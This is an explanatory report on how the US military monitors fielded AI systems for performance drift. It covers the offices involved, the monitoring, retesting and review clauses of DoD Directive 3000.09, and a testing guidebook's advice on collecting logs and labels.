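# Who Monitors US Military AI After It Is Fielded

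## Monitoring after fielding and the offices involved

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analyzing data on an AI system in use to learn whether it still performs as it did when officials approved it. No single office in the US military does all of this work. The offices that buy AI systems do some of it, and independent testers, a central AI office, the companies that supply the models and the units that use them can each do other parts. Most of these bodies belong to the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. President Trump ordered the second name in 2025, but a formal change needs an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

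### Performance drift

Suppose a military service buys a model that draws boxes around vehicles in drone video. In tests on desert footage, it finds 90 of every 100 vehicles, and officials approve it for fielding, which means making it available for real operations and not just tests or exercises. A year later, the vendor sends a software update. A few weeks after that, a unit takes the system to a forested region, where it finds 60 of every 100. (These figures are illustrative.) The unit gets no error message. A missed vehicle has no box around it on the screen, and an analyst who looks mainly at the boxes has little reason to search for it.

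This fall is an example of performance drift, a change in a model's accuracy after fielding because its inputs, environment, use or software have changed. Here the terrain and the software changed at nearly the same time, so the cause is unclear. One way to find it is to run the old version of the model on the forest footage and the new version on the desert footage. If the old version also finds about 60 vehicles in 100 over forest, the terrain is the likely cause, and the model needs training on forest images. If the new version now does badly over desert too, the update probably broke something, and going back to the earlier version may be enough. These tests are a small job for anyone who has both versions and both sets of footage. But the vendor may have the old version, the unit the forest footage, and the testers the desert footage with the right answers marked on it.

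*Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force, calls it a certainty that models in use will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. In its example, a model mislabels an object that was not in its training data, and the image then informs a targeting decision. The committee wanted the Air Force to be able to notice such deviations during operations, retrain the model on the new observations, and then evaluate it under both the old and new conditions. Testing under both matters because retraining a model to work better over forest can make its results worse over desert.

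Testing before fielding differs from monitoring afterward. According to the National Academies, the Air Force traditionally begins with developmental testing, which checks a system against its technical specifications. Operational testing then shows whether representative users can accomplish the mission with the system in realistic conditions. A system that passes both is fielded, and some years later it reaches a milestone called full operational capability, which completes its testing and development. The committee thought this sequence had served most weapon systems well for 70 years but fails for AI and software. Testers choose the conditions and know the right answers, whereas conditions in the field depend on the weather, the mission and the enemy, and there are no right answers to check the system against until a person marks the vehicles by hand in a sample of the footage.

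Automatic checks inside the system do not fill that gap either. The drone software might hide detections with low confidence scores, or warn the operator when the camera fails. These checks help during use, but a confidence cut-off that engineers chose using desert footage may work no better in forest than the model does, and the model can give a wrong answer a high score. A check on single images also cannot show that the rate of missed vehicles has doubled since spring. The logs from these checks contribute to monitoring only if someone collects and reads them.

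### Five tasks that different offices can hold

It is easy to ask who "owns" monitoring and get a different, perfectly sincere answer from each office, because ownership covers five tasks:

- **Setting the standard.** Someone has to write down what counts as good enough: how many vehicles in 100, from what altitude, over which terrain, and how far the figure may fall before anyone must act. The 90 from the approval test cannot serve as a standard for forest, since it came from desert footage alone.
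- **Collecting the data.** The system has to record its video, the model's outputs and the analysts' corrections, and someone has to get those records home. Such records are called operational data.
- **Analysing the data.** People have to label a sample, compare it with the model's outputs and work out why the two differ.
- **Deciding what to do.** The choices include a new test, a return to the earlier version, a rule that restricts the model to desert, and withdrawal.
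- **Paying.** Storage, bandwidth, labelling and retesting all cost money, and they go on costing money for as long as the system is in use.

Monitoring tasks are divided among several organizations because each has different access, skills and authority. The unit in the forest has the footage but probably no one to label it. Its commander can tell analysts to stop relying on the tool immediately but may not have the authority to order a repair. The vendor knows the model best but has a commercial interest in a good score, which is a reason to have someone else do the scoring. An independent tester can provide an unbiased score but does not control the contract under which the vendor would fix the problem.

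Responsibility for monitoring is divided from the data collection stage. The National Academies committee noted that an aircraft can send back usable data only if its requirements, and those of its sensors, provide for recording it. The people who buy the aircraft make that decision, often years before a unit flies it. The unit then controls what happens in the field, which often lacks the constant high-bandwidth connection that commercial monitoring tools are designed for.

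Some of the division of work is deliberate and sensible, but work can stop at each hand-off. A unit may save months of footage that nobody has the money to label, or an analyst may find that accuracy has fallen but have no agreed threshold to compare it with. For weapons with autonomous functions, DoD Directive 3000.09 assigns some of these tasks to named officials.

### Program offices and the executives above them

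A program office manages a system's development, purchase and updates. It usually sits inside a Component, the department's word for a major part such as a military department, a combatant command or a defense agency. In the Air Force, the program office also writes the master plan for testing, including its thresholds and evaluation criteria, so it has considerable influence over the standard before the system reaches a unit.

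In November 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives, who each oversee a group of related programs, would replace program executive officers. Lopez (2026), in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*, quotes Hegseth's description of the new executive as "the single accountable official for portfolio outcomes", with a direct line of authority from the program manager. The Air Force had such executives in all 17 of its portfolios by 4 July 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force delivers on acquisition transformation, redesignates executives as PAEs*. In the Army they answer to two chiefs, one for requirements and one for acquisition, according to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*. Drones may be handled differently, since the department has also created a Pentagon-level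 team to buy them, as Vincent (2026) describes in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*.

Under the U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, published in November 2025, portfolio executives are to have more freedom to move money and trade one requirement against another, and they are to supervise testing staff directly. On paper, this would give them enough control over monitoring to hire people to label forest footage, order a retest and restrict the model until the results came in. But Hegseth also wants them to put time to field and mission outcomes first when they make trade-offs. A labelling team would draw on the same budget as the next delivery, and these priorities would probably lead executives to fund the delivery in most cases, though no one has yet shown that this happens.

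### The testers

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, an abbreviation also used for the office) is the Pentagon's independent overseer of realistic testing. Under *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code, the President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, and the Director can give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The law also makes the Director independent of every official responsible for acquisition. Under a separate section of the Code, the Director's findings on some major programs go to Congress as well as to the Secretary. The department cut back the office in 2025 and has since ended its public reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

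The law defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to determine whether an item is effective and suitable for typical military users, along with the evaluation of the results. The Director must "monitor and review" all such testing. On a plain reading, that is a duty to watch tests, and a unit's everyday flights over forest are not tests. This section of the law therefore does not by itself make DOT&E responsible for noticing what happens on those flights.

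Operational test agencies, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, do most of the testing. Each belongs to a military service and tests systems with typical users in realistic conditions. The agencies are separate from the program offices but sit inside their service, and the head of each military department must promptly report its operational test results to DOT&E.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, or USD(R&E), oversees developmental testing, which comes before operational testing. The law allows DOT&E only to advise on that earlier testing. This division is hard to maintain when an AI model changes every few weeks, and the National Academies committee found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI.

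### The central AI office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads AI policy across the department, and the abbreviation also refers to the office. The CDAO reported to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, and has since reported one level lower, to USD(R&E). On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office and said existing programs would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Guidance and audits written before then use the older name.

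*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the clearest account of the CDAO's role. According to the report, the CDAO writes guidance on Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy AI. The Components carry out the guidance and find the people and resources to do so. CDAO officials told GAO that their Responsible AI Division had the task of building trust through testing and monitoring. However, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

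The CDAO writes the department's guidance and also runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and intelligence work. In November 2026 Vincent asked who Maven's program director was, and Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm a name. By then the office's website listed only its two most senior officials, so an outside vendor, a congressional committee or a unit with a complaint about the software would have had trouble identifying the director from it.

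### Commands and vendors

Combatant commands run military operations, most of them within one region of the world, and answer to the Secretary of Defense. The services supply the commands' forces and much of their equipment, so the first evidence of drift often reaches a command that did not buy the system. Some AI also reaches commands through the central office. The CDAO has listed among its projects a network of AI agents for US Indo-Pacific Command, with the first targeting agents due within a year.

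Vendors are outside the chain of command. Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, owes the department only what its contracts and the law require. Those contracts largely determine what the government can learn about a vendor's model. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) cites an Air Force complaint, made in GAO's survey of ten Components, that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. An analyst using such a model can measure a drop in its accuracy over forest and still be unable to tell why it happened.

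### How many systems there are to monitor

CDAO officials told GAO that the department had counted 378 AI use cases as of February 2026. A use case is a specific scenario in which the department employs AI. It may depend on several models or share one with other use cases, so the figure is not a count of models. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the officials were still seeking information and thought the true total was probably higher.

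The count of 378 also looks low for an organisation of the Pentagon's size that has told all its Components to become "AI first". The Department of Defense is exempt from the federal requirement to keep an inventory of AI uses, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The 11 other agencies that GAO selected for that study reported a total of 1,110 use cases in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Agencies may define "use case" differently, so the comparison is rough.

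A department-wide list matters for problems that cross program boundaries, though a program office can monitor its own system without one. If the update to the vehicle model turns out to be faulty, and four other units have installed it under different contracts, a central office can warn them only if it knows that they have it and which version. Nobody can budget for monitoring a system that no one has reported, either. A reliable total is also needed to check a claim such as "most fielded AI is monitored".

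The missing entries are probably not a random sample. In 2023, the National Academies committee said that the few Air Force examples it knew of, including Project Maven, were AI capabilities added to major programs after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process. Such additions seem the easiest to leave off a list, and they may also have started with the least formal testing.

Being on the list also does not guarantee that a system is monitored. GAO's survey, which ran from June to August 2025, asked each of the ten Components about one selected use case. EconoTimes reports that seven respondents said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three did not know. Ten cases are too few to generalise from, and the seven respondents were describing planned monitoring.

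## How DoD Directive 3000.09 divides the duty to monitor weapons

The second version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), makes the Component that owns a fielded weapon mainly responsible for monitoring it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for the data, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering coordinates with the Component, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer advises the Secretary. The directive does not specify which office within the Component does the monitoring, what level of accuracy is acceptable, what schedule to follow or where the money comes from. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued one.

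### Which systems the directive covers

Under the glossary's definition, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose its own targets and attack them after someone has switched it on, with no more input from a person. It counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a missile sent to hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

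The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design through use. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and any autonomous or semi-autonomous system that is not a weapon system. A model that draws boxes around vehicles in video from an unarmed surveillance drone is probably excluded, both because the platform is unarmed and because the model is not part of a weapon system. If so, the directive gives nobody a duty to notice when the model performs badly, for example over forest.

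The directive also does not cover science and technology work, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023, according to Breaking Defense. But the glossary's definition of fielding includes any weapon that the military makes available for operational use, even a prototype, so the fielding rules apply once a service sends a prototype drone on operations.

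### The Component's duty and its two overseers

Clauses 2.9.b(3) and 3.d require the owning Component to "provide for monitoring". The Component must identify when a change in the weapon's design or surroundings requires more testing, and then act on it. The aim is to stay confident that the weapon will resist outside interference and avoid unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to hit. Providing for monitoring means arranging it, so the Component could assign the work to a program office, a government laboratory or the vendor.

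This aim is narrower than catching performance drift. Suppose a missile's recognition software used to find 90 of every 100 tanks and now finds 60, but is no more likely than before to mistake a bus for a tank. The soldiers who rely on the missile are in more danger, but the monitoring clauses do not clearly apply. They would clearly apply if the software still found 90 tanks but had begun to mistake buses for tanks. A Component could justify monitoring for both problems, because the glossary's definition of failure includes any loss of intended function, but it could meet the letter of the monitoring clauses by checking only for the second.

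It may be unclear which Component owns a weapon, since the glossary doesn't define "owning Component". For example, a munition that the Army develops and the Marine Corps also buys has two plausible owners. Clause 2.9 places the duty on the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command, and the directors of defense agencies and field activities. It omits the other combatant commands, which may soon matter for drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command that would bring together the military's scattered drone efforts and reach initial operational capability by October 2027. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and its planners aim to discuss acquisition powers with Congress by the end of 2026. If the new command buys its own armed drones,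 it would arguably be an owning Component under clause 3.d, but clause 2.9 would not give its commander the duties that go with ownership. An update to the directive could fix this by adding that commander to clause 2.9.

Clauses 2.3.h and 2.5.d give USD(R&E) and DOT&E the same duty to coordinate with the Component on monitoring. Clause 2.5.c also requires DOT&E to set standards for collecting data after fielding and for "monitoring and assessment by programs". The phrase "by programs" is the closest the directive comes to naming the office that does the monitoring. The clause also extends DOT&E's role beyond the operational tests it oversees under Title 10.

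DOT&E evaluates only the weapons on its oversight list, but the testing and monitoring rules in section 3 apply whether or not a weapon is on that list. If a cheap drone were not on it, the drone's program would still have to follow DOT&E's data standards, but the directive would not require DOT&E to check that it did.

### The central AI office and the commanders

Under clause 2.8.a, the CDAO "monitors and evaluates AI capabilities in and cybersecurity for" autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and advises the Secretary on them. This seems narrower than a central monitoring duty, because the rest of the clause refers to a paragraph on system safety, tamper protection and cybersecurity, and to the department's cybersecurity instruction. The 2012 version of the directive gave the department's Chief Information Officer a similar duty that covered only information assurance. The 2023 version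 seems to have moved that cybersecurity duty to the new AI office and added AI to it.

Even on the broad reading, the CDAO can only advise. The directive gives the office no power to demand a program's logs, order a new test or stop a unit from using a weapon. Because the CDAO now reports to USD(R&E), a warning about a weapon whose performance is drifting may have to go through that official to reach the Secretary. Most of the CDAO's other tasks in the directive come before fielding, such as giving guidance on how to test AI in weapons and working with the testing offices on common tools.

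Clause 2.12.a requires combatant commanders to use a weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, training and approval. This can prevent some drift. A commander who knows that testers tried a munition only over desert has good reason not to use it over forest. But conditions can also shift slowly around a unit that has not moved, as the seasons change or the enemy improves its camouflage, and then there is no obvious moment when the commander goes beyond what testers covered.

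Section 2.12 does not require commanders to report that a weapon has started to perform worse. The closest provision is clause 2.12.e, under which commanders identify "warfighter priorities and operational needs" through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which is a way to ask for new equipment. A commander could use it to complain about a weapon's declining performance, but the complaint would go to the Chairman first and then have to be passed down to a program office. A Component that wants reports from the field has to set up its own reporting channel, and the directive gives it no authority to make a combatant command use that channel.

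### Retesting after a change

Clause 3.c applies after the initial operational test, the first formal test of a weapon in realistic conditions. From then on, "system data will be collected" as DOT&E directs, but the clause does not specify who collects it. Any change to the weapon must also go through suitable testing to make sure the weapon's critical safety features still work.

Two technical terms determine how much testing a change may need. An operating state is the condition a system is in at a given moment, such as searching for a target or tracking one. A state transition matrix is a table of which states can follow which. For an imaginary munition with four states, it might look like this:

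| From | To searching | To tracking | To attacking | To link lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attacking | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| Link lost | Yes | No | No | – |

The munition can attack only something that it has first tracked, and it cannot go straight into an attack after losing its radio link. If a software update changed only the "No" under "To attacking" in the last row to a "Yes", the munition could begin an attack while out of contact with its operator. Under clause 3.c(2), DOT&E may require a new operational test of the whole system after such a change. If the update adds a fifth state, such as waiting on the ground, DOT&E can direct tests of how the munition behaves in that state.

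These terms suit software with a fixed set of modes better than they suit a trained model. Retraining the munition's recognition model on forest images need not add a state or change a cell in the table. The munition still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order, but it may attack different things. The general rule in clause 3.c still covers the retraining, because it applies to any change, and testers must check that the safety features work. But the retraining does not trigger the two specific provisions for fuller testing unless DOT&E defines the states in much finer detail. The glossary would allow that, since it describes an operating state only as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status.

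The testing rule in clause 3.c also applies only when the weapon itself changes. If the software stays the same and the unit moves from desert to forest, only the Component's monitoring duty under clause 3.d can lead to a new test.

### The check before fielding

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons meant for attack twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second.

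At this second review, the officials must verify under clause 4.1.d(2) that "a monitoring regime is in place". The regime must identify and address changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. This requirement is broader than the Component's continuing duty, which covers only design and environment. The regime would cover a new camera that produces slightly different images, or crews who have started to use the weapon at night. This is the monitoring provision most likely to get a program manager's attention, because a weapon that needs the review cannot go to units until it passes.

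But the officials review the monitoring regime before the weapon has produced any operational data, and no clause requires them to check a year later whether anyone is running it. A program could have a good plan and a full team at the review, lose the team in the next budget, and still keep its approval. The reviewers must also confirm that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior found in operations, but that ability is of little use if the team that would have found the behavior is gone.

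Under clauses 1.2.c(2) and 4.1.a, an approved weapon needs a new senior review, both before development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, operational environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the earlier approval, so that it falls outside what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially". The Component must submit the weapon for review, but it may first ask a department-wide working group whether a review is needed.

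A vendor that updates its model every few weeks could make twenty small changes, none of them substantial on its own. Under the directive, the baseline is the version that officials approved, not last month's, so small changes can add up to a substantial one. But the directive does not assign anyone to keep the approved version and measure the newest one against it.

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review under clause 1.2.d:

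- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks, under an operator's supervision and against equipment only
- autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, with the same two limits
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

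Exempt weapons remain under section 3, so their Components must still provide for monitoring, but three senior officials do not verify that the monitoring exists. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must ensure that acquisition guidance requires programs to document why a weapon is exempt, but that record covers the weapon's intended use, not its monitoring.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review under clause 4.2. The waiver covers section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, but not the Component's duty in section 3. A weapon rushed to the field has probably had less testing than most and so needs monitoring more, yet the department can waive the check that monitoring is in place. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative draft in AGORA's archive of AI laws and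 policies, would require notice of such waivers.

Outsiders can hardly judge how well the check works. Reviewers may have made serious monitoring a condition of every approval so far, or they may have accepted monitoring plans without question. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department still said little about how it applies the directive.

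### Three systems with the same fault

Suppose the Army uses one model in three systems to recognize enemy rocket launchers. After some months, the enemy begins to hide its launchers under farm tarpaulins. Engineers retrain the model on pictures of the disguised launchers, and it then starts to mistake hay trailers for launchers.

The **autonomous loitering munition** in this example is a small drone that circles over an area until it finds a launcher, then dives into it and explodes. It is an autonomous weapon system because it selects and attacks its own targets. None of the exemptions fits because it does not defend anything, so every monitoring clause applies. Before fielding, senior officials have to verify that a monitoring regime is in place. If the munition strikes a hay trailer, that is an unintended engagement, so the Army has to find out that conditions have changed and arrange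 more testing. If engineers retrain the munition, clause 3.c requires testing again. If they also teach it to attack radars, the new set of targets probably requires a new senior review.

Evidence is hard to collect in practice because the munition destroys its own recorder when it hits something. Unless it sends pictures back first, the Army may never learn what it hit. The review before fielding is a good time to ask whether it can send them, while engineers can still add a way to do so.

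**A semi-autonomous missile.** An armed drone's software marks possible launchers on a screen, an operator picks one, and a missile homes in on it. Under the directive's glossary, a semi-autonomous weapon may identify, point out and rank targets, provided the operator keeps control over which ones to engage. This weapon therefore does not need the senior review, so no senior official has to verify that it has a monitoring regime. The Army has the same duty to provide for monitoring as it does for the munition, and the same retesting rules apply.

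The case for the lighter treatment is that an operator can look at the hay trailer and reject it. This works well when the picture is clear and there is time to study it, but less well when the screen shows forty marks and the launchers are about to fire. Each rejection also provides a label without extra work, because it records a case where an operator disagreed with the model, but the directive doesn't specifically require anyone to save it. If a later update lets the missile switch to another launcher without asking the operator, the weapon becomes autonomous and needs senior approval before it goes back into use.

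**Targeting software that only recommends.** A program at a headquarters searches satellite images and drone video and lists suggested targets. An officer approves some of them, and aircraft not connected to the program carry out the strikes. Clause 1.1.b(7) excludes systems that are not weapon systems. The directive uses the department's dictionary definition of a weapon system and does not address software like this. The glossary's entry on semi-autonomous weapons mentions "cuing potential targets to operators" only as something that a weapon system does.

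The more natural reading of the directive leaves the software out, because a program that supplies lists to a dozen kinds of aircraft is hard to describe as part of any one of them. There would be a good argument that the directive covers the software if it were part of an aircraft's own firing controls. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. CSIS thinks this would require an updated definition, which supports the view that the present one does not cover such software.

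The table shows which provisions reach each system. The last column assumes that the software is not part of a weapon system.

| Provision | Loitering munition | Semi-autonomous missile | Recommend-only software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officials verify a monitoring regime before fielding (4.1.d(2)) | Yes, unless waived | No | No |
| Component provides for monitoring (2.9.b(3), 3.d) | Yes | Yes | No |
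| DOT&E sets data standards (2.5.c) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing after changes (3.c) | Yes | Yes | No |
| CDAO monitors and advises (2.8.a) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commander uses it as tested and approved (2.12.a) | Yes | Yes | No |
| New senior review after a substantial change (1.2.c(2), 4.1.a) | Yes | Only if it becomes autonomous | No |

All three systems could destroy the same hay trailer. The recommending software could cause many such strikes because its lists go to many aircraft, but the directive probably does not require anyone to monitor it. Other rules, such as the Responsible AI guidance, may still apply. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, since AI leaves people less time to step in. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,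 critics warn* that the critics' concern went beyond weapons that select and engage targets themselves. If they are right, an officer's approval of the list is a weak substitute for monitoring. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### What the directive leaves to other rules

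Clause 3.d leaves the Army a lot to decide. "The owning Component" is the whole Army, and apart from the passing mention of programs in clause 2.5.c, no clause assigns monitoring to a particular office. The directive does not set a measure of performance to track. It does not specify how many hay trailers hit in a thousand attacks are too many, or whether someone should review the data weekly or yearly. It also does not name an official who must suspend a weapon while testers investigate. The department's AI ethical principles, which the directive repeats, require that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not assign that decision to anyone.

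The directive has only one sentence about expenses. It requires home offices to pay for the travel of their staff who serve on the working group that supports the senior reviews.

There are good reasons to keep some of this out of a directive. Directive 3000.09 covers guided missiles, guns that defend ships and drones that hunt for targets, and one threshold could not suit them all. A ship's gun might fire in combat once in several years, so a monthly report on its accuracy there would usually be blank, while a heavily used loitering munition might need a weekly report. Directives also change slowly. The first version of 3000.09 lasted just over ten years, and a measure of accuracy chosen in 2012 would have been badly out of date by the end. The directive instead tells DOT&E to set standards, the CDAO to issue guidance on testing AI, and the Under Secretary for Policy to issue guidance on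 implementation and review it as technology changes. DOT&E, for example, has a manual on testing AI.

This is a convincing reason to leave metrics, thresholds and schedules out of the directive. It is a weaker reason to leave out the responsible office and the budget, which do not go out of date when the technology changes. The directive could require each Component to name an official for every fielded weapon and to include monitoring in that weapon's budget. The directive also sets no deadline for the lower-level standards. A Component that finds no usable standard must still provide for monitoring, but it can decide for itself what that means. This is more worrying because of the cuts to DOT&E, which is supposed to write the data standards.

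### The 2012 version and the 2026 update

Most of these monitoring duties date from 2023. The original policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not require anyone to monitor how a weapon performed after fielding. Commanders had to use weapons in keeping with their testing, as they do now. After changes, testers had to run a regression test, which repeats earlier checks to see whether an update has broken something that used to work. But if nobody altered the software, the testing rules required no further tests, even if the weapon went from desert to forest.

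The revision changed monitoring more than Pentagon officials suggested when it came out. Horowitz called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said that the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news article, described the core of the policy as unchanged. That is fair for the requirement of human judgment over the use of force and for the basic design of the senior review. For monitoring, however, the new version added the Component's duty, the two coordinating roles, DOT&E's data standards and the check before fielding. It also set out when a modified weapon needs a new review.

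The 2023 text is looser than the 2012 text in a few places. The 2012 version required tests of every new or revised operating state, while the 2023 version requires them "as directed by the DOT&E". The DOT&E could use this discretion to fit each test to the risk, but it might direct fewer tests if it is overstretched. The 2023 text also replaces the regression test with the department's "best-available" methods. The 2012 waiver clause made an exception for the legal review, which could not be waived, and the 2023 clause leaves that exception out. The omission may have little practical effect, because a separate clause that the waiver does not cover still requires a legal review.

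The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. In late July, Tan described the update as pending. It remains unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

The memorandum gives the drafters reasons both to keep and to cut the monitoring rules. It calls for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the senior review is the most obvious barrier in the directive, so the check on monitoring regimes may be at risk along with it. But the memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An update would probably not meet that requirement with less monitoring than the 2023 text provides for. The memorandum also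 defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and analyzing a loss of performance, but none of its public orders uses the term, so the definition creates no duty by itself.

Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to US troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons and from targeting recommendations. The 2023 text probably does not cover software that recommends targets. A proposal in Congress would write the directive's review into law, and a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. With yearly reviews, the Pentagon could now correct a poorly chosen threshold within about a year, which weakens the argument that directives change too slowly to contain detail.

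## Program offices: collecting data and deciding when to retest

Program offices are well placed to monitor fielded AI because they manage the contract, the updates and the records of earlier tests. A Pentagon guidebook from February 2025 describes how they and their testers could do this, but the guidebook is mostly advice. Directive 3000.09 requires a Component to provide for monitoring its weapons. For other AI, such as software that marks vehicles in surveillance video, it is hard to find a rule that clearly requires a program office to keep measuring accuracy.

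### What is advice and what is binding

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes from the office that oversees developmental testing under USD(R&E). It is written for government test teams and mostly makes recommendations. One checklist includes questions about fielded systems: whether the program has plans to track drift, whether the diagnostics and test facilities from development will still be funded, whether anyone has chosen metrics that show when to retrain, and whether the people who can retrain the model will still be there. The guidebook states that not every program needs to answer every question, and a program manager could answer no to all four without breaking any of its rules.

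DoD Instruction 5000.61, on models and simulations, binds programs, and the guidebook treats it as covering AI models and their data. Models that support the department's work must be verified and validated throughout their lives, and an official must accredit, or formally approve, them for a specific use. Verification checks that a model does its task reasonably well on data it has not seen. Validation checks that that performance is good enough for where and how troops will use the model.

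On this reading, an accreditation for desert footage does not automatically cover forest, and the program office would need a new accreditation before a unit used the vehicle model in forest. But the instruction leaves the details to the Components, and in February 2025 there were still no published procedures or standards for accrediting machine-learning models.

The guidebook wrongly describes the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as mandatory for all AI-enabled systems. The directive requires them only for certain autonomous weapons, so a translation program, for example, does not need the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve its monitoring plan.

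The table sets the guidebook's advice beside the two binding documents.

| Step | Who does it, under the guidebook | What Directive 3000.09 or Instruction 5000.61 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Plan data collection | Testers and designers, from early development | A monitoring regime before fielding, for autonomous weapons that need senior review |
| Bring back the logs | Nobody named | For weapons, data collection as DOT&E directs |
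| Label a sample | Nobody named for fielded systems | Nothing specific |
| Compare with the approved baseline | Testers | For weapons, the Component provides for monitoring |
| Set the level that triggers action | Testers and users | Nothing specific |
| Retrain and retest | Developers retrain, testers evaluate | For weapons, testing after any change; for models generally, verification and validation throughout their lives |
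| Restrict or withdraw | "Decision makers", not named | Commanders use weapons as tested and approved |
| Pay | Nobody named | Nothing specific |

### Planning, logs and labels

Under the guidebook, testers should meet designers early in development, years before there is anything to monitor, to agree on what the system will record. Some records that reveal drift, such as the scores for all the boxes the software did not show, are of no use to the crew during a flight. A designer short of storage and power will leave such records out unless someone argues for them, and the guidebook gives testers that job.

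The program manager also works with the chief developmental tester, the chief engineer and the operational test agency to draw up a table called the Integrated Decision Support Key. It matches each coming decision with the data needed to make it. For example, a row could pair the decision on whether to keep using the vehicle model over forest with labeled forest footage. The guidebook suggests marking each test activity in the table as one-time, repeated or nearly continuous, so the table is an obvious place to record plans for monitoring. The contract must then give the government access to the data.

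After a system is fielded, someone has to retrieve its logs. The 2023 Air Force study, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, suggests that units with poor connections will probably need some computers and trained people of their own, so that they can retrain and retest models in the field and send the results back later. This would fix problems sooner, but it would also create more versions of each model. If six units each retrain the vehicle model, the program office has to monitor six models that the approval test didn't cover.

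Units can also send less data. Some makers of self-driving cars save data selectively from moments when the driver and the software disagree, as the National Academies committee noted. A military version would save the clips in which an analyst deletes a box. Those clips work very well for retraining but poorly for measuring accuracy, because they consist mostly of errors and omit every error the analyst missed. To measure accuracy fairly, a program also needs a small random sample of the remaining footage.

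Software can do the first check without labeled data. The usual method, according to the guidebook, is to compare recent inputs with the data used to train and test the model. If the training images were mostly sand and last week's were mostly trees, software can flag the change overnight. But this shows only that the inputs have changed, and the model may still work well on trees. To find out whether it does, people have to mark which of its answers are right.

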